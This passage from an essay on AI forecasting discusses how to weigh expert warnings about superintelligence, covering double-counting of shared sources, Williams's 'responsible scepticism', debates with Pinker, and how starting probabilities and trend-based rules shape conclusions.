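Something similar happened in November 2026, after Alexandr Wang wrote, in response to the Riemann announcement, that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams reported that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari then asked how many more engineers and scientists had to give warnings, and that Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction. The politicians had no evidence of their own. They were passing on Hinton's older estimate and Wang's response to one proof, so a reader should count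 two sources of alarm here rather than four.

METR's study of Anthropic likewise changed the views of Lifland, Kokotajlo and Davidson, and was one of Christiano's two reasons for expecting powerful AI sooner. It makes more sense to count the study once than once for each person it persuaded. Their agreement is some further evidence, because each of them could have found a fault in the study, and Tadepalli did raise doubts about it. But it is much weaker evidence than four separate investigations would have been.

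### Williams's responsible scepticism

Williams, a philosopher, calls his middle position "responsible" scepticism. In his essay of 22 November 2026, he divides the "superintelligence perspective" into three predictions: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. He doubts the predicted speed and scale, but not the direction.

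A responsible sceptic has to accept what current systems can do. That rules out dismissing them as fancy auto-complete, confidently predicting that deep learning is about to stall, or assuming that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. The sceptic also has to admit that the believers might be right, and Williams thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

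He includes the psychologist Steven Pinker among the responsible sceptics, but Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accuses Pinker of having found further progress implausible at every generation of language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Alexander is not neutral, since he helped to write *AI 2027*, but he is right that sceptics should answer for their past predictions too.

Williams argues, as one reason for doubt, that extraordinary things rarely happen, so people should start with a low probability for the largest and fastest transformation in history. The sceptic's reversal that raised a starting probability of 30% to 63% would raise one of 1% to only about 4%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong a piece of testimony is as evidence and still end up with very different probabilities.

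The 2022 tournament offers some help in choosing a starting point. Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, that nothing will change and that current trends will continue. Williams's default resembles the rule that nothing will change, which would have failed badly on AI test scores. The rule that trends continue would have done better there, and it predicts that AI's abilities will keep growing quickly. But American incomes have grown steadily since 1870, and the same rule predicts that they will keep doing so, with no sudden transformation. Anyone who expects a transformation has to believe that the growth in AI's abilities will break the trend in incomes.
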